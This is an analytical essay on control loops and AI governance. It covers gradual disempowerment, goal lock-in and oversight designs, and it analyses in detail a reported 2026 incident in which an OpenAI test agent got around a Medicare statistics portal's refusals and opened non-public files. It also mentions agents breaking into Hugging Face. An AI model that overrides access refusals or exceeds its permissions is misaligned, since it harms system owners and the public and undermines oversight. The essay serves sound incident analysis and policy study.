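Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes from two groups of doctors, one with a chatbot's help and one without. A classifier could hardly tell the two groups' notes apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught. An institution can measure this in its own work by planting known errors among real cases and removing any that staff miss before those errors cause harm.

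### Building feedback and human authority into the system

Some designs build the checks into the AI system from the start. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes six layers. The first turns values such as fairness into measurable limits, and the second maps whom the system could harm. The third adds technical safeguards, including a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person. The fourth tracks how users respond, for example whether they accept every recommendation. The fifth monitors the system in use and triggers a correction when the system crosses a limit. In the sixth, a board of people reviews alerts, hears appeals and can change the limits or restore an earlier version of the model.

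This is a complete control loop with a slower goal-revising loop above it. Basir also asks for the smallest correction that brings the system back within its limits, which should reduce overcorrection. The value of the design depends on what it measures, however. One measure is

autonomy = 1 − (decisions by the machine alone ÷ all decisions)

with an illustrative minimum of 0.8. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends three minutes on each of the 8,000 that need human involvement, the work takes 400 hours, or 50 people working eight hours each. An office that can't afford this will be tempted to count decisions that a person could have overridden but never read. Basir's definition may allow it, since it treats a decision as the machine's alone only when people have no meaningful chance to review, override or contest it. On a generous reading, Robodebt would have scored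 well, because recipients could appeal.

The measure of fairness drift has a similar gap. It compares the system's current behaviour with its initial behaviour, so a system that was unfair from the start and hasn't changed shows no drift. Basir's limit on the difference in error rates between groups could catch such a system, if someone knows the correct decisions. The rule about uncertain cases also fails when the model is confidently wrong.

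Basir illustrates the design with hospital triage, driverless cars and public benefits, but reports no deployment and does not claim to guarantee that a system will stay within its limits. Basir also warns that the arrangement could become symbolic without trained auditors and clear procedures.

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) doubts that people can supervise systems action by action, because they can check a smaller share of actions as systems become more autonomous. Chai would divide a system into modules that compete for computing resources, so that each module does better by behaving well than by behaving badly. People would still choose the modules, set the rules and monitor the results. The argument is theoretical. To create that incentive, designers would also need a measure of bad behaviour that the modules can't game.

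Danzig suggests treating a model more like a junior official than like an ordinary machine. An agency tests a new official, gives him limited powers and extends or withdraws them as it reviews his work. This approach suits systems that face situations nobody tested them in, but a model can change much faster than an official. When a supplier replaces the model overnight, the agency's records describe a system it no longer uses. The new version should start with limited powers again, even if it has the same name.

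## Who sets the goal, and whether it can still be changed

Limiting a model's powers, testing each new version and auditing the results help a control loop reach its goal, whatever the goal is. An agency can take all these precautions and still use the model for something that harms the people the agency serves. Similarly, China's grain quotas kept most cities above subsistence while the villages starved.

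### Reading a purpose from behaviour

Many institutions have a stated goal that doesn't match what they do, and markets have no stated goal. Stafford Beer's rule for such cases was that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". The maxim is useful to a consultant whose clients defend a failing programme by repeating its aims. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do".

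The blogger Scott Alexander objects that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) turns every failure and side effect into an aim. By that rule, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would include emitting carbon dioxide. His *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* adds the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme, but whose behaviour is still much easier to predict if we assume it is trying to keep them out. In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, Reddy replies that judging purpose by behaviour is often a useful heuristic.

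Powers's test offers a position between the two. An outcome is a goal of the loop if the loop acts to restore it when something disturbs it. When a better drug raises the hospital's cure rate to 80%, nobody tries to lower it, but when a shortage of nurses reduces the rate, managers hire. So the hospital is working to raise the rate. Two-thirds is only the point where its efforts and the disease balance, just as the weak heater settled below its goal. If electric buses cut emissions, the bus company won't try to restore them, so the emissions are a side effect.

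The test can also help show which of several suspected goals a government is pursuing. One of Alexander's readers thinks his government raises house prices to benefit owners. Alexander lists other possible causes in his own country, including residents who want quiet, low-density streets and environmentalists who oppose building on open land. Suppose a town's main employer closes and house prices fall by a third. If the council then approves fewer homes until prices recover, it is trying to keep prices up. If it keeps rejecting tall buildings as before, it is probably trying to keep density low, and the high prices were a side effect.

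Knowing about a side effect changes who is responsible for it. If officials know of a harm, have an easy way to avoid it and repeatedly decline to use it, the harm may still not be their goal, but they have shown how little it matters to them. For example, the officials who concealed the legal advice on Robodebt did not necessarily want people to be billed for debts they didn't owe.

### Loops that change other loops

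Ashby's homeostat, described in *Design for a Brain* (1952), could adapt when one of its connections was reversed. A thermostat can't adapt in this way if its heater works backwards. The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position sets the current that the unit sends to the other three. With some settings of the connections, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they swing further out. When a magnet swings beyond about 45 degrees, a switch changes the connections to a new setting, taken from a table of random numbers, and keeps switching until the magnet stays within the limit. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection, and the machine went through three unstable settings before the fourth worked.

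Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes the definition, which requires a second feedback that works intermittently and "at a much slower order of speed" than the first. Ashby compared it with an ordinary autopilot whose controls are connected in reverse. The ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, whereas an ultrastable one would change its own connections until the plane flew level.

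An institution that changes its rules after a crisis works in roughly this way, and it shares some of the homeostat's weaknesses. Random search is slow if everything has to be right at once. If an office has ten rules, each with an even chance of being right, it needs 1,024 attempts on average to get all ten right. If it can judge each rule separately, it needs an average of two attempts per rule, which is a good reason to try reforms one at a time. Another test shows why repealing a bad rule can make things worse at first. Ashby joined two magnets with a glass fibre, and the machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed it, the machine became unstable.

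The homeostat changes its responses but not its goal, since only its builder could move the 45-degree limit. In the 1970s the American organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of organisational learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects errors while keeping its goals and assumptions, as when a school responds to poor exam results with extra lessons. In double-loop learning, it changes the goals and assumptions themselves, as when the school asks whether the exam tests the right things. Argyris and Schön thought that organisations rarely manage double-loop learning, because questioning a goal embarrasses the people who set it. Staff learn not to raise the subject or mention that they are avoiding it.

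Elections avoid this difficulty by giving the decision to people outside the organisation. Voters can replace the government that sets a ministry's goals without persuading any official that the old goals were wrong. Constitutional amendment is an even slower loop that can change how elections work.

Chin and colleagues count the inability to reset goals as a separate way of losing control. A group may be unable to agree on any goal, or may keep pursuing one that it can't reach. It may also lose the ability to set goals in one area of life while keeping it in others. Disruption alone can cause any of these, even if no AI takes control.

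### Slower, but not too slow

A loop that changes goals has to keep each one long enough for the results to show whether it is failing. If a policy closes a fifth of the remaining gap in school attendance each year, 80% of the original gap is left after one year and 33% after five. A minister who judges the policy after a year may abandon it even though it works. If each new minister does the same, the gap barely shrinks and nobody learns which policy was best.

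Delay also protects against temporary majorities. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If a harmful amendment has a 30% chance of passing each vote, a useful one has a 70% chance, and the two votes are independent, requiring both cuts the chances to 9% and 49%. The second vote blocks most of the harmful amendments that pass the first, but also nearly a third of the useful ones.

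If the loop is too slow, people have to live with a mistake for a long time. The American states ratified a ban on alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, after years of smuggling and organised crime. Repeal, like any constitutional amendment, needed the approval of three-quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and today the thirteen least populous have less than 5% of the country's population.

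How fast the loop that sets the goal should run depends on the loop it controls. If a benefits agency uses software that revises its rules every week, the software makes about 200 revisions between elections held four years apart. Voters can still judge the overall result, but by then some harm may be permanent. The faster loop can also influence the slower one, as when a company pays for the campaigns of the politicians who regulate it.

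### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose the ability to change society's goals without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people's work and thought.
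3. AI that replaces people reduces this dependence, and so weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a loss of influence in one leads to losses in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable even to secure food and shelter.

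Each system depends on people in a different way. Shops supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they do useful work. A government needs people to pay taxes, follow laws and serve in its army, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures depend on people to pass ideas on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, but it could survive if machines were able to spread it.

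People can lose influence to AI without anyone wanting that to happen. A firm that keeps its staff loses customers to a rival that uses AI to sell more cheaply, and a country that keeps human analysts may fall behind one that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but their share of influence shrinks, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

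### What supports each step

The second step has the most historical evidence. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These figures show that the economy depends on people, but not that this dependence is why it serves them. Kulveit and colleagues also point to governments that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

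The third step is a forecast. Labour's share of income stayed steady through a century of new machines, which counts somewhat against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones, whereas AI may do the complex ones too. This remains untested in any economy. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, high wages would be poor evidence that people are safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall would respond late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other quantities, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

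Small-scale evidence for the fourth step comes from competing German petrol stations, which earned higher margins with pricing software. An example of the fifth is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes.

How far such effects spread depends on their strength. Say that each percentage point of economic influence that people lose costs them half a point of political influence, and that each point of political influence lost costs half a point of economic influence in return. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to

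10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13 points

and stops there. If both figures were 1.2 instead of 0.5, their product would be above one, and the losses would keep growing until something else stopped them. Nobody has measured these figures, and the sixth step depends on them, or on each system drifting a long way by itself.

Using one system to repair another can also backfire. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep consumer spending up. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

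*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) identifies another assumption in accounts of this kind, that progress in AI continues without interruption. AI needs chips, electricity and investors. Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or bring a hostile government to power, and either could stop the process halfway. That might save people's influence, but a crisis large enough to do so would itself do a lot of damage.

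### Whether a bureaucracy can do without people

*AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) rejects the idea that AI could produce a bureaucracy without humans. It defines a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, and counts markets and bureaucracies as earlier examples. A language model fits the definition because it connects its users with the many people who wrote the texts it learned from, although users seem to be dealing only with a machine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that such models are not primarily intelligent agents.

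In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell writes that accounts of very capable AI treat a bureaucracy as a way to carry out orders from the top, and its lower ranks mainly as an obstacle. He thinks this view helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American federal administration. Other reformers want more freedom for officials and better feedback between top and bottom, so that measures, and perhaps even goals, change as people understand a problem better. He suspects the difference resembles the one between Soviet plans to run the whole economy by computer and Beer's management cybernetics.

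In Argyris and Schön's terms, officials do some of the double-loop learning. A caseworker who sees that a rule is hurting the families it was meant to help can tell a superior, or interpret the rule generously in the meantime. Software that simply applied the rule would be faster, but it would remove one way the government finds out that the rule is wrong.

This is a good argument that such a bureaucracy would serve the public badly, but it doesn't show that no one will build one. A ruler who values obedience above good service may prefer it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't require a state with no officials, because a government that depends on 500 people can ignore the public more easily than one that depends on 50,000. They say explicitly that the process doesn't require AI systems to act as agents. They and Farrell and Shalizi agree that the important effects of AI will come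 through markets and governments.

The claim that models are not agents has also become harder to defend since hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face without instructions. But nobody has shown that AI can run a tax office for ten years, which requires different abilities from breaking into a company's computers.

### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, much recent debate has been about this paper and *AI 2027*, a scenario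 of much faster change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, because control doesn't require being cleverer than the machine. Companies can monitor a system, limit its access and shut it down, and they have a reason to, since errors cost money. More and more human work would then consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it.

If adoption takes fifty years, governments will have many chances to notice a problem and respond. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is already gradual, and slow adoption doesn't remove the incentives behind it. Adoption can also be quick in some places, as Anthropic's use of Claude in its own research suggests, although a company that builds the model has unusually few obstacles to using it.

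Oversight jobs would preserve people's influence only if the overseers could refuse to cooperate and the company couldn't easily manage without them. The overseers would also have to notice problems, which people checking AI output often fail to do. Even perfect human control of AI could mean control by very few people. A company whose systems follow every instruction from its board is under human control, but most of the public has no say in what it does.

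### Law, ownership and votes

People may not need to be useful to keep their influence. Retired people are good evidence for this. Most no longer work, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote in large numbers. They also show that a group can live for decades on rights it acquired earlier.

Retired people have never made up almost the whole population, and they live in states that still need workers and soldiers. Many of those workers and soldiers have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Voting might not protect everyone in a state that needed nobody's work. Elections would remain, but officials might depend on AI for advice on what the law means and how to change it, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from protests if it ignored an election result.

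Property could protect people if they owned the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 20%, the family is 63% richer after ten years, but its share of the economy has fallen by about three-quarters. A family that owned shares in every company, and reinvested enough, would avoid this decline. Most families own little, so spreading ownership widely would take a political decision, and people have more power to win that decision while employers still need them.

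Law has a similar problem of timing. Courts can uphold a right against a powerful company or government, as they eventually helped to do in Australia over Robodebt. But judges depend on others to carry out their rulings, and legislators can repeal most rights. Kulveit and colleagues propose legal limits on what AI may decide or own, but they expect these to delay the problem rather than solve it, since countries and companies that ignored the limits would gain an advantage. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

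### Goals that could last indefinitely

So far, no regime has kept its goals for ever. Leaders die, their successors want something else, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the mental work people do could remove these causes of change. They describe how an institution might preserve a goal:

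1. It stores a detailed description of the goal in many digital copies, and regularly compares and repairs them.
2. AI systems that share the goal do the institution's work. They don't age, and other copies can check each of them for drift.
3. The institution has enough economic and military power to prevent anyone else from overthrowing it.

They argue that such an institution could pursue the same goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

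The first step is the easiest to check. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and a majority vote repairs the copies every year. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with nine, about once in 80 million. But these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If one flaw can corrupt all nine, the extra copies add little, as with the panel of AI judges that made similar errors. Engineers can make copies of a stored text independent by keeping them on different machines in different places, but AI systems that share a design may also share its mistakes.

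A text can also survive while people disagree about what it means. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, so that later systems could consult them about cases the founders didn't foresee. This would help only if the founders had first given an AI system the goal they intended. Laboratories can't yet do that reliably, so a lasting institution might preserve a goal that nobody wanted. The third step is uncertain too, because rival powers would have strong reasons to stop anyone who came close to it.

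If lock-in became possible, it would protect good and bad goals equally well. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Many of the people who wrote and ratified that clause considered it a reasonable compromise. If they had been able to make the clause permanent and enforce it without human help, later generations could not have corrected it by vote or by war.

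One response is to protect the means of correction instead of particular goals. Germany's constitution bars any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves most policy open. Someone still has to decide who may vote and what dignity requires, and can get both wrong. Another option is to let rules expire unless a legislature renews them. When people are unsure about a rule, it makes sense to start with an expiry date, because they can make the rule permanent later but couldn't reverse a truly permanent one. But if a ban on slavery expired every twenty years, its opponents would have a chance to block each renewal.

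## A procedure for analysing a loop, applied to an AI incident

Repairing a control loop requires knowing which part failed. The eight steps below examine each part of a loop to find the fault. The example is a breach in June 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

The website was a statistics portal that researchers use to look up health spending under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about spending on medicines. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. But the delays that followed could have been just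 as long after a serious breach.

### The eight steps

1. Draw the boundary. Include everyone whose actions could have changed the outcome.
2. Name the controlled variable, and say whose goal it serves.
3. List who or what senses, decides and acts.
4. Measure the delay at each stage, using dates.
5. Compare the variety of responses with the variety of disturbances. Look for cases that need different treatment but get the same.
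6. Find out who gains from distorting the signal or holding it back.
7. Find the goal-revising loop: who can change the goal or the rules, and how long that takes.
8. State what observation would prove the analysis wrong.

The first two steps often need a second try, because the later ones can reveal that someone important is outside the boundary.

### Applying the steps to the portal

The failure is visible only if the boundary includes OpenAI, Services Australia (the agency that runs the portal) and the mailbox that connected them. A loop drawn around OpenAI alone looks fairly healthy, because the company searched its records, found the breach and reported it. So does one drawn around Services Australia alone, because the agency closed the portal within two weeks of reading OpenAI's message.

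The variable worth controlling is the time between an agent's unauthorised entry and the moment the system's owner can respond. Keeping it short serves the owner and the public. In June, apparently nobody had agreed on a limit for this time, and nothing reduced it as it grew, so the arrangement would have failed Powers's test.

The portal's own security, OpenAI's monitoring of the test and OpenAI's later search of its records could each have detected the entry, but only the search did. OpenAI began the search, which covered billions of runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then decided when to tell the agency, and only the agency could close the portal.

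The dates come mostly from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). All are in Australian time.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the files, 19 June | OpenAI has recorded the incident, 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident, 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September | at least 29 days |
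| Email arrives, 10 September | Staff see it, 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Staff see it, 11 September | Staff confirm the flaw, 15 September | 4 days |
| Staff confirm the flaw, 15 September | Prime Minister's office hears, 19 September | 4 days |
| Prime Minister's office hears, 19 September | Prime Minister tells the public, 24 September | 5 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the gap between the breach and the email as 84 days, using the American date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days.

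About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew about the flaw and the agency didn't. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a short warning first and the details later, at the risk of occasional false alarms. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes a minister's estimate that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours. If that is roughly right, someone else could have used the flaw many times in those 29 days.

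OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. A hoax and a report of a real breach therefore got the same treatment at the same speed, although they needed different responses. A separate address for AI developers, with someone on call, would distinguish the cases that matter most, so Ashby's law doesn't require hundreds of extra responses here.

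Reporting promptly could have hurt OpenAI's reputation and possibly led to a criminal case. This doesn't show that it delayed on purpose, but CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The government also had a reason to control the news, since its own systems had missed the breach. The emails show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

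Both sides have since begun to change their rules. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email. Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware notes that these include cases that affect outsiders, so a case like the Medicare breach would have no firm deadline, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

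The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address the causes.

In this analysis, the main failure was in sensing and the second was the decision to wait. The first finding would be wrong if OpenAI's records showed that someone saw an alert in June and dismissed it, because the fault would then lie in the decision to dismiss it. If the records showed that staff worked on the case every day until 10 September and couldn't have identified the portal sooner, the 29 days would be due to slow investigation rather than a choice to wait.

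### Leveson's method: looking for unsafe actions

Engineers have a more detailed method for the middle steps. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP in the early 2000s. Older models trace an accident through a chain of failures, such as a cracked pipe, a leak and a fire. Leveson argued that an accident can also happen when every part works as designed, because nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. Often a controller (a person, a program or an agency) acts on a mistaken model of the process it controls.

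Her method for finding hazards in advance, STPA, has four stages. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, showing who can instruct whom and what information comes back. They then go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe, and finally work out what could cause each unsafe action. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

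| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the portal |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | OpenAI doesn't stop the agent after the portal refuses it |
| Someone takes an action that creates a hazard | OpenAI publishes details of the flaw while the portal is still open |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | OpenAI warns the agency weeks after finding the breach |
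| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | OpenAI ends its search of the records after finding one breach |

The examples in the first and third rows happened. The other two are hazards that an analyst would also have to consider.

Leveson and her colleagues cite many comparisons in which STPA found the hazards that older methods found and others, often involving software or poor communication. Many of these comparisons come from people who favour the method, and a longer list of hazards doesn't prove that fewer accidents follow. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method in which analysts consider how each part could fail. They applied both to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

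Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent inside a company, and found possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. In 2026 Aarya Doshi and colleagues proposed using STPA to identify hazards in an agent's work and turn them into rules that software can enforce, such as limits on where the agent may send confidential data. These studies show that STPA can be applied to AI agents, but not that it reduces incidents for the developers who use it.

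If OpenAI had analysed its test this way, it would have had to ask what the agent would do when a website refused it access, and who would tell the website's owner if the agent got in anyway. The company might still have judged the risk too small to act on.

### A checklist of failures

Chin and colleagues' list of ways to lose control is a quicker check. It follows their four conditions for being in control, with the loop itself divided into sensing, deciding and intervening. The middle column below is a shortened version of the list.

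| Part of control | Failures to look for | In the portal case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Nobody can set a goal, goals are out of reach, or nobody can change them | There was apparently no agreed time limit for warning the owner |
| Sensing | Missing, biased, coarse or outdated readings | The agency noticed nothing, and OpenAI found the breach in old records |
| Deciding | Paralysis, rigidity, faulty reasoning, or decisions that feed on their own effects | OpenAI spent at least four weeks checking before it sent a warning |
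| Intervening | No action, or action at the wrong time or place | The warning came late and went to a public mailbox |
| Variety | Too little strength, speed or reach, checks too far apart, or too many small problems at once | Staff read the mailbox once a day, and OpenAI had billions of runs to search |
| Alignment | Parts that work against the whole or each other, goals that drift, or a poor proxy for the goal | The agent kept looking for an answer after the portal had refused it |

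The portal case has an entry in every row, which is a reason for caution. Chin and colleagues accept that one event often fits several categories. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. An analyst could call this insufficient variety, because the seal couldn't cope with the cold, or misalignment, because the aim of launching quickly conflicted with launching safely. Depending on which description they chose, the analyst might recommend a better seal or a different schedule.

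An analyst can therefore use the list as a reminder of causes to investigate, but not to rank them. The dates are more useful for ranking in this case. The paper illustrates its categories with examples but doesn't test whether different analysts would classify the same incident the same way. Several teams could test this by separately classifying the same ten incidents and comparing their answers.

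### Beer's five functions and the Chilean trial

Stafford Beer's viable system model is more useful when the problem lies in how a whole organisation fits together. It lists five functions that an organisation needs to survive:

1. Operations do the organisation's main work.
2. Coordination keeps the operating units from getting in each other's way.
3. Management of the present allocates resources and checks the units' work.
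4. Intelligence watches the outside world and prepares for the future.
5. Policy sets the organisation's purpose and settles conflicts between present and future needs.

Each operating unit should contain the same five functions on a smaller scale. An analyst looks for a function that nobody performs, or for two that don't communicate. At Services Australia, running the portal was part of operations, and the mailbox was part of intelligence, because it brought in warnings from outside. The agency had given the mailbox very little staff time. Beer also wanted urgent alarms to bypass the usual layers of management, but this alarm took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

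The model is harder to apply to the gap between OpenAI and the agency, because they are separate organisations with no common management. A regulator could coordinate them, but the model doesn't show what powers the regulator would need.

Beer's work in Chile began in 1971, when Fernando Flores, an official in Salvador Allende's government, invited him to help manage the country's newly nationalised industries. The project, called Cybersyn, connected factories to the capital by telex, a network for typed messages. Its software was meant to flag unusual changes in production, and its designers built a prototype control room. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to learn about shortages and direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before the control room was in regular use.

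The strike is the best evidence in the project's favour, but it mainly shows the value of fast messages. A telex network would have helped a government whatever its theory of management. Most later evidence for the model comes from case studies by people who applied it, and these studies usually lack a similar organisation for comparison.

### Diagrams of loops and stocks

System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s, uses diagrams that help an analyst see how a loop behaves over time. In a causal loop diagram, an arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs has negative feedback, and any other loop has positive feedback.

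Suppose that more disclosures bring a company more bad publicity (plus), that bad publicity makes it less willing to search its records (minus), and that more searching leads to more disclosures (plus). The one minus sign makes this negative feedback, which would keep disclosures low. But if outsiders keep exposing incidents anyway, bad publicity may make the company search harder. The second sign then becomes a plus, and the feedback is positive. We can't tell from the diagram which sign is right, so we have to find out how companies respond.

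A stock-and-flow diagram adds quantities. A stock is an amount that builds up, like water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. If the flows are steady,

incidents not yet reported = new incidents per week × average weeks until the report

Suppose a developer's agents enter two systems a week without permission, and each owner finds out 12 weeks later. At any time, 24 owners don't yet know that an agent has been in their systems. Cutting the delay to three weeks would reduce that number to six, even if the agents behaved no better.

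People find such accumulation hard to work out. In experiments by John Sterman and colleagues, people saw a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Fewer than half could tell when the shop was fullest, which is when departures overtake arrivals. This is a good reason to calculate stocks instead of guessing, but it doesn't show that people who draw the diagrams make better decisions.

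### Which delays the reporting laws would shorten

California and New York have passed laws that limit how long a developer may take to report certain AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days after the developer discovers a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

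Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

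The table shows what these deadlines would have meant if each had applied and the clock had started on 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for the report | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| California | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

All the time saved comes from the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. None of these rules would have shortened the 54 days before that, because their deadlines start running only when the developer finds something. They may even give a developer a reason not to look. A rule requiring monitoring during tests could shorten the first delay, and an agency could shorten the later ones by reading its mail more often.

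The rules would probably not have saved any time. California's definition covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase such a risk. New York's amended definition is similar. The portal breach injured nobody, and opening files of health statistics is far from a catastrophe. Europe's definition of a serious incident also requires particular kinds of serious harm. Even if the breach had met one of these definitions, the report would have gone to an office in California, New York or Brussels, which would still have had to tell Services Australia.

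The start of the reporting clock also matters, because a company that is still "validating" an incident can argue that it hasn't yet discovered one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with this by also starting the clock when the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

Australia's rule is still unsettled. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said reporting would be mandatory, and that the government said it would have to be immediate. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics reports that companies that report in time can expect some protection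 from penalties, which would weaken their reason not to look for breaches. To shorten the delay in this case, the rule would have to cover breaches that do little harm and require the developer to tell the system's owner directly.

### How aviation collects reports

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines.

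The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove the names before sharing what they learn. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reports the violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

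The scheme gives people a reason to report early, whereas a legal deadline mainly deters companies from reporting late. It also collects near misses, which California's definition mostly leaves out. But it doesn't replace compulsory reports. American airlines must still notify accident investigators immediately after an accident. Confidential reports, like complaints, also can't show how often a mistake happens.

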